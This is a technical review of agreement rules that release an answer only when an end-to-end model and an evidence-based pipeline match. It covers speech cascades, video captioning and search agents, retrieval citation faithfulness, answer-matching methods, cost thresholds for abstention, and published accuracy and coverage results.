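In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether speech models behave differently from cascades. Many speech models contain an existing language model, called the backbone. For each of three open speech models, Billa built a cascade from the recogniser Whisper and the same backbone. Because both systems use the same language model, a difference in their answers should come from how they handle audio. The full study compared four speech models with five cascades on six tasks, using 27,300 audio files.

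The hypothesis is that if the transcript contains everything needed for a task, a speech model and its matched cascade will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table gives κ between each of two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and its matched cascade.

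| Task | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade at classifying news by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of these joint errors the transcription was correct, so the errors came from the language model they shared. For example, both classed a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song as business, while the answer key had it as science and technology.

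An agreement rule could raise accuracy only slightly for this pair. If the four topics are about equally common, a κ of 0.93 means the two systems agree on about 95% of items. Ultravox alone was right on 83.3%. Even if the cascade matched all of Ultravox's correct answers, selective accuracy would be 83.3 / 95, or about 88%.

Qwen2-Audio diverged more, but some of that divergence is of little use. It was right on only 52.8% of the sarcasm clips, barely better than chance, and a predictor that is nearly guessing will often disagree with almost any other predictor.

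The matched design also changed the conclusion about Ultravox. On commonsense questions, its agreement with a cascade (κ) was 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model and 0.78 when it used the matched one. Without the matched comparison, someone might have attributed disagreement caused by the language models to the audio pathway.

Billa used a method called LEACE to erase the components of Ultravox's and Qwen2-Audio's internal states that predict words. Both models' accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3% on every task. Erasing the same number of random components reduced accuracy far less, though Ultravox still lost 12 points on commonsense questions. Both speech models therefore depend on something like an internal transcript. But Qwen2-Audio still answers differently from its cascade, so this dependence is not enough to predict shared errors.

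Billa used synthetic voices for the tasks that should need only a transcript, which may have made the pathways look more alike than they are. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked the same 126 unanswerable questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. A cascade that was allowed to abstain still answered 11.1% of them with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human voices. Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6% and 72.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human speech caused transcription errors such as "Ontario" for "Monterey", and only the cascade depends on the transcript.

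Noise can also affect the two pathways differently. When background chatter was as loud as the speech, one of Billa's cascades lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the tasks. A builder should therefore measure agreement on recordings like those the system will receive.

### Video: frames, clips and captions

A video model receives sampled frames, whereas a pipeline may search for relevant clips, or write captions and answer from the text. *CapMem* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,000 four-option questions about first-person videos. Each model answered once from frames and once from its own captions. Without any video, the models scored 26–31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so memory contributed little.

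GPT-5.2 scored 37.3% when answering directly from video frames and 52.0% with captions for every 30 seconds of video. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse with captions, at 55.7% against 58.8%, although its frame score came from only part of the test. The captioning step covered the whole video at one frame per second, while direct answering was limited to 768 frames, so the two pathways differed in the visual evidence they used as well as in whether the model received it as frames or text.

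Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of representation by giving models either frames or captions made from the same frames. On videos longer than 20 minutes, six models did better with 30-second captions than with frames, by 3.2 points on average. Representation alone therefore makes a modest difference. On shorter videos, one-minute captions did worse than frames.

Captions also add errors. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) found factual errors in 24.9% to 46.4% of video captions, depending on the model. If the same model writes the captions and answers from the frames, it may misidentify an object both times, and both routes will then give the same wrong answer.

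### Evidence that does not determine the answer

A pipeline can retrieve evidence and still answer from memory. *VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies video agents, which search a long video over several rounds before answering. It uses the term "evidence misalignment" for cases where the answer is correct but the evidence gathered does not support it.

They used two tests. The temporal test checks whether any clip the agent accessed overlaps a section that human annotators marked as relevant. The threshold is lenient, at 5% of the combined length of the two. The semantic test has a language model judge whether the agent's record of its search supports the answer. Each test gives the share of correct answers that lack support:

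unsupported share = P(evidence test fails | answer correct)

For six earlier agents on LVBench, a benchmark of videos over an hour long, this share was 50–89% on the temporal test and 38–71% on the semantic test. VideoAgent gave 84% of its correct answers without accessing a marked section. Some of these answers may have had other support, since a detail can appear outside the marked section, and the semantic test depends on the judging model. But the figures are too high to assume that a pipeline got its answers by looking at the video.

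Longer searches did not help. In two of the agents, semantic support declined as the search record grew, while access to relevant sections levelled off early. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy much faster than it raised temporal support.

Qiu and colleagues' remedy, also called VideoSEAL, separates searching from answering. A planner proposes clips, and an inspector receives only the question and the proposed frames. The inspector answers if it judges the frames sufficient and otherwise sends the planner back to search. The unsupported share fell to 41% on the temporal test and 11% on the semantic test. With the same models and training reward, having the inspector instead of the planner give the final answer raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.1%.

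A model can also cite passages it did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether cited passages had determined the answer. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model has used the passages if it outputs the false value, and its memory if it repeats the original.

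Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The rate rose with size within one model family, but the choice of family mattered at least as much as size. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a reader could not tell the two apart by checking for a citation.

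Automatic checks for textual support did no better. Abbas and colleagues used a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim, but its AUROC for telling whether a claim came from the passage or from memory was indistinguishable from chance for all six models. In ordinary use, such a check can't establish where a claim came from, because the passage may also support a claim that came from memory.

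The percentages depend on the size of the edit. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A model that normally uses the passage might also reject an implausible date, and the test would count that as memory. Even so, most answers followed the edited text. The text pipelines in this study used their evidence far more reliably than the video agents did, although the two studies measure different things.

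Answers from memory weaken an agreement rule most when the end-to-end model and the pipeline share a backbone. If both output a loan's old due date from memory, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the date is correct, regardless of which pages the pipeline cites.

### Checks a builder can run

The simplest way to check whether the pipeline relies on its evidence is to remove the evidence and run it again. If it still gives the same answers, they may be coming from memory. In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) discarded every question that GPT-4o could answer without documents before they compared whole-document models with retrieval. Correct answers to the remaining questions are more likely to depend on the documents, but those questions are also harder than the ones users will ask.

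Xia and colleagues removed evidence more carefully, replacing the relevant pages with irrelevant ones from the same document and keeping the total at 16 so that the input length did not change. For questions that needed two pages, the benefit of OCR text fell from 12.5 points to 6.6 with one of the pages missing and 3.0 with both missing. Text from an unrelated document gave no detectable benefit. They also searched the remaining text for the answer, because documents can repeat figures on other pages. For single-passage questions, the answer was still there in 12.4% of cases.

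Swapping a fact gives a clearer result than deleting it. After a deletion, a model may repeat its answer because another passage supports it, whereas a swap forces a choice between the old value and the new one. The edit has to be thorough. Abbas and colleagues at first left passage titles unchanged, so a model could take the original year from titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. They also excluded questions that contained the value. Both small and large changes are worth trying, since a model may detect the manipulation. The largest model they tested objected to the altered source in about a quarter of cases.

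For video, Qiu and colleagues swapped whole clips. An inspector based on Qwen2.5-VL answered 78.4% of the time when given a clip from the marked section and 24.2% of the time when given a random clip from elsewhere. When it answered from the wrong clip, it was still right 61.1% of the time, so correct answers alone would not have revealed that the evidence was missing.

To find out what the pathway contributes, a builder can run both pathways with the same backbone, as Billa did, and then change the backbone while keeping the pathway fixed. Using the same backbone is useful for diagnosis, but two different models may be preferable in the finished system because they remove one source of shared errors.

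Finally, the builder should use questions with known answers to tabulate how often both systems are right, only the end-to-end model is right, only the pipeline is right, and both are wrong. Pyo and colleagues report three of these four figures for their table question-answering systems, and the fourth can be calculated from the end-to-end model's accuracy of 81.7%.

| | End-to-end model right | End-to-end model wrong |
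|---|---|---|
| Program right | 2,783 | 315 |
| Program wrong | 768 | about 480 |

Both systems fail on 480 questions, roughly twice the approximately 230 expected if their errors were independent, even though they use different models and reasoning procedures. The last cell needs to be split further into identical and different wrong answers, because the agreement rule's selective accuracy would be 85% if all 480 pairs of wrong answers were identical and 100% if none were.

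Someone should then read the identical wrong answers, because the answer key may be wrong. Pyo and colleagues found that it sometimes was, and correcting its clear mistakes raised each system's measured accuracy by about one percentage point.

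## Comparing the answers and acting on the result

The agreement rule takes only a few lines of pseudocode. In the loan example, `source` is the 240-page annual report.

```
function respond(question, source):
    a = end_to_end_model(question, source)
    b = evidence_pipeline(question, source)   # does not receive a

    if a or b is a decline or unreadable:
        return ABSTAIN

    if same_answer(question, normalise(a), normalise(b)):
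        return a, with the evidence for b
    return ABSTAIN
```

Neither predictor receives the other's answer. If the pipeline's language model had "2029" in its input, it might repeat that date, and the match would be weak evidence, as in Laplace's problem of witnesses who can hear each other.

Normalising the answers removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, punctuation and date formats. Instructing both predictors to answer in the same form, such as a four-digit year, makes this easier.

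### When a predictor declines

Either predictor may decline to answer, with output such as "The report does not give a due date". The pseudocode abstains in that case, and it must not count two declines as a match. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) describes how agreement between declines can mislead. Several language models filled in database fields from police descriptions of road crashes. Their outputs for light and road-surface conditions were nearly unanimous, but only because almost all the models had declined to fill in those fields.

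A looser rule checks an answer only when there is a usable second answer to compare it with. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared a model's answer from retrieved passages with the same model's closed-book answer. If the model declined to answer with the passages, the system abstained. If it declined without them, or stated a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system released the passage-based answer unchecked. This preserves coverage when the model can answer few questions from memory, but it mixes checked and unchecked answers. One small model declined 95% of the closed-book questions on a multi-step data set, so its passage-based answers were rarely checked.

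Software also has to recognise when a system has declined to answer, which can be difficult. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a language model and a human annotator disagreed about whether a response was an abstention in 16% of cases. Setiawan avoided this problem by forcing every output into a fixed format with a field that contains either "answer" or "abstain".

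### Deciding whether two answers match

A comparison can produce a false mismatch, where it treats equivalent answers as different and reduces coverage, or a false match, where it treats different answers as equivalent and usually reduces accuracy.

In the earlier example with related errors, both predictors are right on 600 of 1,000 questions, give the same wrong answer on 90 and differ on 310. If the comparison misses a fifth of the true matches at random, coverage falls from 69% to 55% but selective accuracy stays at 87.0%. If it instead accepts a fifth of the mismatches at random and releases the end-to-end model's answer, coverage rises to 75% and selective accuracy falls to 83.8%. False matches lower selective accuracy more when true matches are more reliable. In the example with independent errors and five options, accepting a fifth of the mismatches would lower it from 96.6% to 89.8%.

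The table lists the common methods, with mostly invented examples of how each can fail.

| Method | Answers match if | False mismatch | False match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | the letters are the same | "B" and "2031", where B is the option 2031 | "B" and "B", where the options were in different orders |
| Numeric tolerance | the numbers are close enough | 6.69 and 6.7, with a tolerance of 0.0001 | 2029 and 2031, with a tolerance of 1% |
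| Exact string | the normalised text is identical | "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" | "Paris" in France and "Paris" in Texas |
| Token-overlap F1 | they share enough words | "2031" and "June 2031" | two long sentences that differ only in the year |
| Entailment | each answer implies the other | "2031" and "June 2031" | "2031" and "after 2028", if one direction is enough |
| Language-model judge | a model outputs that they are equivalent | an unusual paraphrase | "fiscal 2031" and "calendar 2031" |

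The right numeric tolerance depends on the question. *Agreement Before Diversity* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats numbers as equal if they are within 0.0001 of each other. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a more lenient grading prompt that accepts 6.69 for 6.7. A tolerance of 1% might suit a company's revenue, but it would be useless for the loan question because 2029 and 2031 differ by only 0.1%.

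Exact string matching rarely produces false matches but misses many true ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "F.B.I." and the bureau's full name. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared exact matching with a language-model judge on 171,228 answers. The judge accepted every answer that exactly matched the reference, and the other answers it accepted made up 32.0% of the total. Exact-match scores fell as answers became longer, even though the answers were no less correct. Answers from two free-text predictors would probably match each other even less often, because both can vary in length and wording.

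Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in first answer + words in second answer)

"2031" and "June 2031" have three words in total and share one, so their F1 is 0.67. Once "the" is removed, "The loan falls due in June 2029" and "The loan falls due in June 2031" have six words each and share five, so their F1 is 0.83. At Setiawan's threshold of 0.8, the equivalent pair fails and the contradictory pair passes. *ListQA* (2026) notes that ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, can also give credit to an answer that has the wrong year. Word overlap also misses equivalent answers that share no words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which score zero.

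Entailment compares meaning, using a model trained to judge whether one statement implies another. The system usually requires each answer to imply the other. "The loan falls due in June 2031" implies "The loan falls due in 2031", but the second does not imply the first, so a two-way test rejects a pair that would satisfy most analysts. Accepting implication in either direction fixes this but lets through vague answers, since "after 2028" follows from both 2029 and 2031.

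A language-model judge can take the question into account, accepting "June 2031" when the question asks for a year and rejecting "2031" when it asks for a month. The prompt in *CorpusQA* (2026) tells the judge to compare two answers without trying to solve the problem. This matters for an agreement rule because a judge that works out its own answer is no longer just comparing the other two. The instructions can also be stricter for some kinds of answer than for others. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judge allows small numeric differences but requires exact dates.

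The judge can be a small model. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* found that models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters differed in judgement accuracy by only 1.4% on average. The smaller model rejected unusual paraphrases more often, which in an agreement rule would reduce coverage rather than accuracy.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested most of these methods against human labels, using four models' answers to 300 questions. For one model on trivia questions, exact matching did poorly, token-overlap F1 was middling and language-model judges did well. The threshold mattered as much as the method, with one version of ROUGE middling at 0.3 but good at 0.1. These tests compared answers with a reference, so the methods might rank differently when comparing two predictors' answers.

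Researchers rarely run this check. Ilia and Aziz found 61 papers on uncertainty in generated text that judged correctness automatically, but only 14 validated the method against human judgement. Poor judging can also distort a study's conclusions. When they ranked seven confidence measures using poor judging methods, the actual best measure often came between fourth and sixth.

### Programs and chemical structures

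String comparison works especially badly for computer programs. *Agreement Before Diversity* takes three samples from one model and keeps the first answer if all three match. Otherwise, it combines the first answer with four from other models into a new one. The three samples matched on 132 of 180 questions (73.3%) in GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, but on only 3 of 175 programming tasks (1.7%). Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the comparison, because independently written programs almost never have the same text. An agreement rule that compared strings would abstain on nearly every programming task, however good the programs were.

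Running the programs solves this problem. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, sampled 100 programs per task from two models and ran them on model-generated inputs. They grouped programs with identical outputs and released one from the largest group if that group was large enough. On another set of tasks from the same programming benchmark, this cut the error rate among released programs from about 65% to 2%. The remaining errors came from misreadings of the task, which repeated sampling tends to reproduce. With a stricter threshold, the method made no errors and still answered 15.6% of the tasks.

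Running programs also catches differences that text comparison might overlook. Changing "<" to "<=" alters one character but can make a correct program wrong. If two programs give different outputs on a share δ of inputs, the probability that m random test inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)^m

If the programs differ on 5% of inputs, 100 random tests would miss the difference 0.6% of the time. But inputs from a language model are not random, and may leave out the same unusual cases that the programs handle badly.

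Chemical structures raise a similar problem, because several different text codes can describe one molecule. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used four recognition models to convert drawings of molecules into text codes, then converted each code into a standard identifier and compared the identifiers. It also tried a looser rule that compared the text codes when this conversion failed. On figures from journal articles, the looser rule raised the number of accepted structures from 6,881 to 9,074. All 2,193 additions were fragments or structures with placeholders, not complete molecules. The models had agreed on outputs that did not answer the question, much as the crash-coding models did when they all declined.

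### When answering after a mismatch pays

When the two answers don't match, the system can abstain, release one predictor's answer, ask a third predictor, or send the question to a person. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Count a right answer as a gain of 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as a loss of c. If the system releases one predictor's answer after every mismatch, and that predictor is right on a share p of the mismatches, the average gain per mismatch is

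p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if

c < p / (1 − p)

In the example with related errors, the end-to-end model is right on 150 of the 310 mismatches, so p is 48.4% and the limit is about 0.94. Releasing its answer is worthwhile only if an error does at least slightly less harm than a right answer does good. The pipeline is right on 100 of the 310, so its limit is 0.48.

The same formula applies to matches. They are right 87.0% of the time, so releasing them pays as long as c is below about 6.7. The agreement rule is therefore the best of these policies when c is between 0.94 and 6.7. If errors are cheaper than that, the system should answer every question with the end-to-end model. If they are more expensive, it should not release even the matching answers. (Chow's rule for rejecting characters gives the same threshold in different units.)

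An operator needs labelled mismatches to estimate p. Using the end-to-end model's overall accuracy of 75% instead would give a limit of 3, which is far too high because mismatches are harder than average.

### Choosing one of the two answers

If the system always releases the same predictor's answer after a mismatch, the comparison is pointless. The two answers are the same on every match, so the system releases that predictor's answer in every case and has the same overall accuracy, 75% or 70% in the example. To do better, it has to choose between the two answers case by case.

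In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SABER, a system that compares a closed-book answer with an answer from a supplied document. Both answers come from the same language model but draw on different evidence. SABER estimates separately whether each answer is right, rather than checking whether they match. It releases the more promising answer, or abstains if neither estimate reaches a threshold.

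The estimates come from the language model's internal states. SABER records one state when the model processes the question alone. The model then generates three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the document, and SABER records more states as the model evaluates each chain. Two small neural networks compute the two estimates from these states. Zhu and colleagues trained the networks on questions with known answers and left the language model unchanged.

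Zhu and colleagues tested SABER with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using about 69,000 question-document pairs per model, divided into training, validation and test sets. Many of the documents contained planted errors. With Llama-3.1-8B, SABER answered 65.0% of the test questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The best prompt-based method answered 59.8% and got 28.8% of those wrong. A right answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, which is the cost rule with c = 1. SABER's average score was 0.44, against 0.25 for the prompt-based method. Unlike the simple agreement rule, SABER has an adjustable threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 lowered the error rate to 7.8% and the share of questions answered to 41.2%.

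The potential benefit is largest where the two predictors are rarely both right. On ConflictBank, a data set of contradictory claims, both of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were right on only 7.7% of questions, while exactly one was right on 73.4%. An agreement rule would have withheld an answer to every question in the second group. This happens less often in ordinary use than in such data sets, and Zhu and colleagues did not include an agreement rule in their comparison.

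SABER also depends on training data that resembles the questions it will receive. With Llama-3.1-8B and abstention disabled, leaving ConflictBank out of the training data lowered SABER's accuracy on that data set from 79.7% to 54.3%. Leaving out any of the other data sets lowered accuracy on the omitted set by less than 10 points for every model. A developer also needs the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

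### Asking a third predictor

Adding predictors and releasing the most common answer often does little to settle mismatches, and *VERDICT* shows why. Its four recognition models are different, but they all use the same image as evidence. On 263 journal images with known structures, the most common output was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the best single model. On three other image sets, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.6.

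The number of matching models predicted very well which outputs were right, with an AUROC of 0.916. When at least two models had to match, the system answered for 81.7% of the images and was right on 88.8% of those. Requiring three raised this selective accuracy to 98.5% but lowered coverage to 52.1%. Agreement could not improve the outputs themselves, because a vote can only select an answer that some model has already produced. Guan and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same images, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The statistical lower bounds for selective accuracy are 82.9% when two models must match and 94.0% when three must.

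Another model can help if it does well where the others fail. On 48 of the images, no two recognition models agreed, and the system's default output was right on only 5. Releasing that output would be worthwhile only if c were below 0.12. Guan and colleagues gave these images to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, which added 27 answers, 20 of them right. That raises the limit on c to 20/7, or about 2.9. Coverage rose to 92.0%, while selective accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 87.2%.

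GPT-5.5 would have been a poor replacement for the four models. On images where exactly two of them gave the same answer, that answer was right 71.8% of the time, while GPT-5.5 was right 50.0% of the time. GPT-5.5's results on the mismatches also may not carry over to other models. In an earlier test on a different subset of images, GPT-4o resolved only one of 15.

Li and colleagues used other models to write a replacement answer after a mismatch. This helps only if it corrects wrong answers more often than it overwrites right ones. On the 48 GPQA questions where the three samples did not all match, the replacements added a net 11 right answers, raising overall accuracy from 68.9% to 75.0%. Here too, the other models should answer or combine answers under a fixed procedure. Letting the original predictors consult each other could turn a mismatch into a match without adding evidence.

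### Sending the question to a person

A reviewer is worth the expense when errors do serious harm and the reviewer is much more accurate than either predictor on mismatches. Suppose c is 2 and the reviewer is right on 95% of mismatches. Each review then gains an average of 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85 times the value of a right answer, before paying for the reviewer's time. Review is better than abstention if it costs less than that.

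The reviewer should receive both answers and the pipeline's evidence. In the loan example, a reviewer who saw "2029" and "2031" alongside page 143 could probably settle the question in a minute. In the example with related errors, one of the two answers is right on 250 of the 310 mismatches, so the reviewer usually has to choose between them. Both are wrong on the other 60, so the reviewer also needs the full document and the option to reject both.

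## Accuracy and coverage measured in question answering

Direct tests of the agreement rule are scarce. Such a test would give an end-to-end model and an evidence-extracting pipeline the same questions about a video, document or recording, then report how often their matching answers were right. The closest published result is for documents, and readers have to calculate the accuracy of the matching answers from other figures. For video, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) measures how risk changes with coverage on 300 questions, but it uses a threshold on one model's confidence rather than agreement with a second predictor.

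Judging an agreement rule requires the accuracy of each predictor alone, the coverage, the selective accuracy and the accuracy on mismatches. No study below reports all of these, but some of the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones.

### Whole documents against retrieved pages

In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts data from reports of clinical trials in one form of advanced prostate cancer. It fills in a table with 133 columns, covering trial design, treatments, outcomes and side effects. Each cell in effect answers a question about one publication.

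Two agents each fill in every column without receiving the other's output. Both use the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, but each has its own instructions. The first receives the whole publication as text and as an image of every page. The second starts without the document, uses search tools to find relevant pages and receives only their text, so it misses any value that appears only in a figure.

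A third agent extracts its own value, compares all three and chooses a final one. A verifier then rereads the cited page. Cells go to a human reviewer if the first two agents disagree or the verifier cannot reproduce the value. Reviewers were sent 15.6% of all cells.

The whole-publication agent scored 89.71% alone and the search agent 92.27%. The full system scored 91.70% before review and 95.22% after it, assuming that the reviewer corrects every error in the queue. Under that assumption, the remaining errors (4.78% of the table) are all in the 84.4% of cells outside the queue, so those cells are 94.3% accurate. The queued cells were about 77% accurate before review.

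Withholding the queued cells, which make up 15.6% of the table, would therefore raise accuracy from the search agent's 92.27% to 94.3%. The gain is modest because the queue contained only 40% of the table's errors. The other 60% were in cells where the two agents agreed.

The two agents fail on the same cells far more often than chance would predict. Ahuja and colleagues calculated that always choosing the better of the two agents' values would score 93.21%. If every cell is simply right or wrong, both agents fail on about 6.8% of cells, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. The agents' shared model may explain some of this overlap, and their shared column definitions probably do too. When Ahuja and colleagues refined these definitions and added notes on how to apply them, both agents improved by about 1.4 percentage points. A few of the apparent shared errors may come from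 wrong reference values, since 0.8% of these values contradict the page they cite.

Of the cells queued for review, 73% contained no error, so most of the reviewer's work would be unnecessary. Some of these cells were probably false mismatches. In one example, the agents disagreed because one had "ADT" (a hormone treatment) and the other "ADT alone".

Many of the matches, however, were between two empty cells. Reviewing these cells as well as the queue would bring the reviewed share to 63.4% and accuracy to 98.04%, which implies that they make up 47.8% of the table and that the empty entry is right in about 94.1% of them. In the 36.6% of cells that would remain unreviewed, both agents gave the same value, and about 94.6% of those values are right. An agreement rule that did not count two empty cells as a match would therefore have a coverage of only 37%, with almost no gain in accuracy. Counting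 them makes sense in this task because "not reported" is itself an answer and usually the right one.

Ahuja and colleagues also tried a stricter design that removed any value the verifier did not reproduce in its own reading. Of the removed values, 53% were correct, and the verifier had often just missed them on the page.

These results come from a single disease area, and the paper does not state how many publications the test included. A language model scored the answers and gave partial credit, so the percentages are average scores and not exactly the share of correct answers.

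### Memory against supplied passages

Setiawan also paired predictors with different evidence, using a rule called P3 to compare passage-based and closed-book answers. The test used 500 questions from Natural Questions, mostly about single facts, and 500 from HotpotQA, which require combining two facts. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions.

Setiawan paired the same questions with passages of different quality. In the supportive condition, the data set marks all five passages as evidence for the answer. In the misleading condition, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one, for example changing the singer "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer", and added four passages without the answer. This worked cleanly for 532 of the questions.

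Setiawan first told the models to abstain if the passages were insufficient. On average, they still answered 41.6% of the questions with a misleading passage and 79.3% of those with supportive passages. P3 reduced these shares to 13.3% and 33.4%. It blocked about two thirds of the answers based on misleading passages, but also more than half of those based on supportive ones.

Setiawan does not report the accuracy of the answers that P3 released, but for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the published percentages fit only one set of counts, shown in the table. An answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference, so the true accuracies are probably somewhat higher. The last row is for P4, a variant that withholds an answer if any retrieved passage contradicts the closed-book answer.

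| Rule | Answers released, good passages (of 500) | Right | Selective accuracy | Answers released, misleading passage (of 202) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 447 | 266 | 59.5% | 150 |
| P3: the two answers match | 123 | 98 | 79.7% | 21 |
| P4: no contradiction | 317 | 185 | 58.4% | 15 |

With good passages, P3 raised selective accuracy by 20 percentage points, but coverage fell to 24.6%. Of the 324 answers it withheld, 168 (51.9%) were right, far more than the number of right answers it released. It withheld so many because Llama's memory was unreliable. On the Natural Questions items that also had a misleading version, Llama's closed-book answers were right only 32.7% of the time, so they often contradicted a correct passage-based answer.

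P4 released many more answers when the passages were good and slightly fewer when they were misleading, but its answers from good passages were no more accurate than unchecked ones. For this model, comparing the two answers helped separate right answers from wrong ones even when the passages were good, while checking the passages for contradictions helped only against planted errors.

Some of the 123 answers that P3 released were never checked for agreement, because P3 also releases a passage-based answer when it has no usable closed-book answer to compare it with. In the most extreme case, Phi-4-mini declined to answer so many HotpotQA questions closed-book that P3 released 300 of its 315 passage-based answers, and their accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 56.3%. This result is not evidence against requiring agreement, because there were hardly any pairs of answers to compare.

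### Database queries against direct table answers

*SYNTQA* (Zhang, Luu and Zhao, 2024) compares two kinds of specialised table model. Their accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper shows how the errors of such a pair overlap. One model, based on T5, writes a database query, working mainly from the column headers, and the database runs the query on the whole table. The other, OmniTab, receives the table as text and outputs an answer directly, but tables too long for its input are cut short. The two methods therefore use different evidence mostly when tables are long.

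The two models failed on different questions. One question asked for the difference between prizes of 300,000 and 250,000. The query correctly returned 50,000, while the end-to-end model gave 200,000. Another question asked for the first Kenyan runner to place. The word "null" in the rank column disrupted the query's sorting, so it returned the wrong runner, while the end-to-end model answered correctly. In a sample of the end-to-end models' errors, 61% involved arithmetic such as counting or averaging.

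On WikiTableQuestions, a set of varied questions about Wikipedia tables, the query model answered 64.7% of the questions correctly and the end-to-end model 62.6%. Exactly one of them was right on 27.6%, so both were right on about 49.9% and both were wrong on 22.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.2%.

Zhang and colleagues trained a selector to choose between the two answers, with no option to abstain. This raised accuracy to 71.6%, compared with 77.5% for a perfect selector. They do not report how often both systems gave the same wrong answer, so their figures give only a range for the coverage and accuracy of an agreement rule. If the wrong answers matched on every question that both systems got wrong, coverage would be 72% and selective accuracy 69%. If they never matched, coverage would be 50% and every released answer would be right.

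The limits are much tighter on WikiSQL, an easier set on which the query model scored 89.6% and the end-to-end model 89.0%. Both were right on about 83.5% of questions and both were wrong on 4.9%. Selective accuracy would be at least 94.5%, even if the two models gave the same answer every time both were wrong.

That lower limit depends heavily on the tables being clean. Zhang and colleagues also tested altered versions of WikiSQL questions and tables. The most damaging change, column extension, reduced the query model's accuracy from 89.6% to 48.7% and the end-to-end model's from 91.6% to 54.8%. The share of questions both got wrong rose from 4.5% to 41.5%, and the lowest possible selective accuracy fell from 95% to 52%. The true figure could be much higher, but an operator could not count on matching answers being as reliable on the altered tables as on the original ones.

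### Different instructions, same evidence

In other studies, the two predictors have the same evidence and differ only in how they use it. These studies indicate how much an agreement rule can gain without a separate evidence pathway.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEPAL*, gave language models three roles, called Direct, Evidence and Verification. The Evidence role is instructed to base its answer on the most relevant definition, fact, principle or passage, but it isn't an evidence-grounded pipeline because it has no search tool and receives no extra documents. All three roles use the same underlying model, with separate additional training for each, and receive the same question, plus the same passage in the one benchmark that supplies passages.

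In each role, one model answers, another criticises the answer, and the first revises it four times. No role receives another role's output. Ren and colleagues tested five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks totalling 23,120 questions. The table gives averages over the 25 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Pair of roles | Accuracy of each alone | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
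|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and Evidence | 74.05% / 74.42% | 79.17% | 81.80% |
| Direct and Verification | 74.05% / 74.71% | 78.70% | 82.04% |
| Evidence and Verification | 74.42% / 74.71% | 79.22% | 82.09% |

Requiring two roles to match raised accuracy by seven to eight percentage points and reduced coverage by about a fifth. Returning the majority answer of all three roles, with Direct's answer as the fallback, gave 76.31% accuracy at full coverage.

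Ren and colleagues do not report accuracy when the roles' answers differ, but it can be calculated for BoolQ if the rule requires all three roles to match. BoolQ is a yes/no benchmark, so wrong answers always match. For Phi-4-mini, all three roles agreed on 81.8% of questions and were all wrong on 8.4% of all questions, so unanimous answers were right 89.7% of the time. The best single role scored 84.6%. On the other 18.2% of questions, the majority answer was right 65% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, unanimous answers covered 71.9% of questions and were right 83.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the best single role and 63% for the majority answer on the remaining questions.

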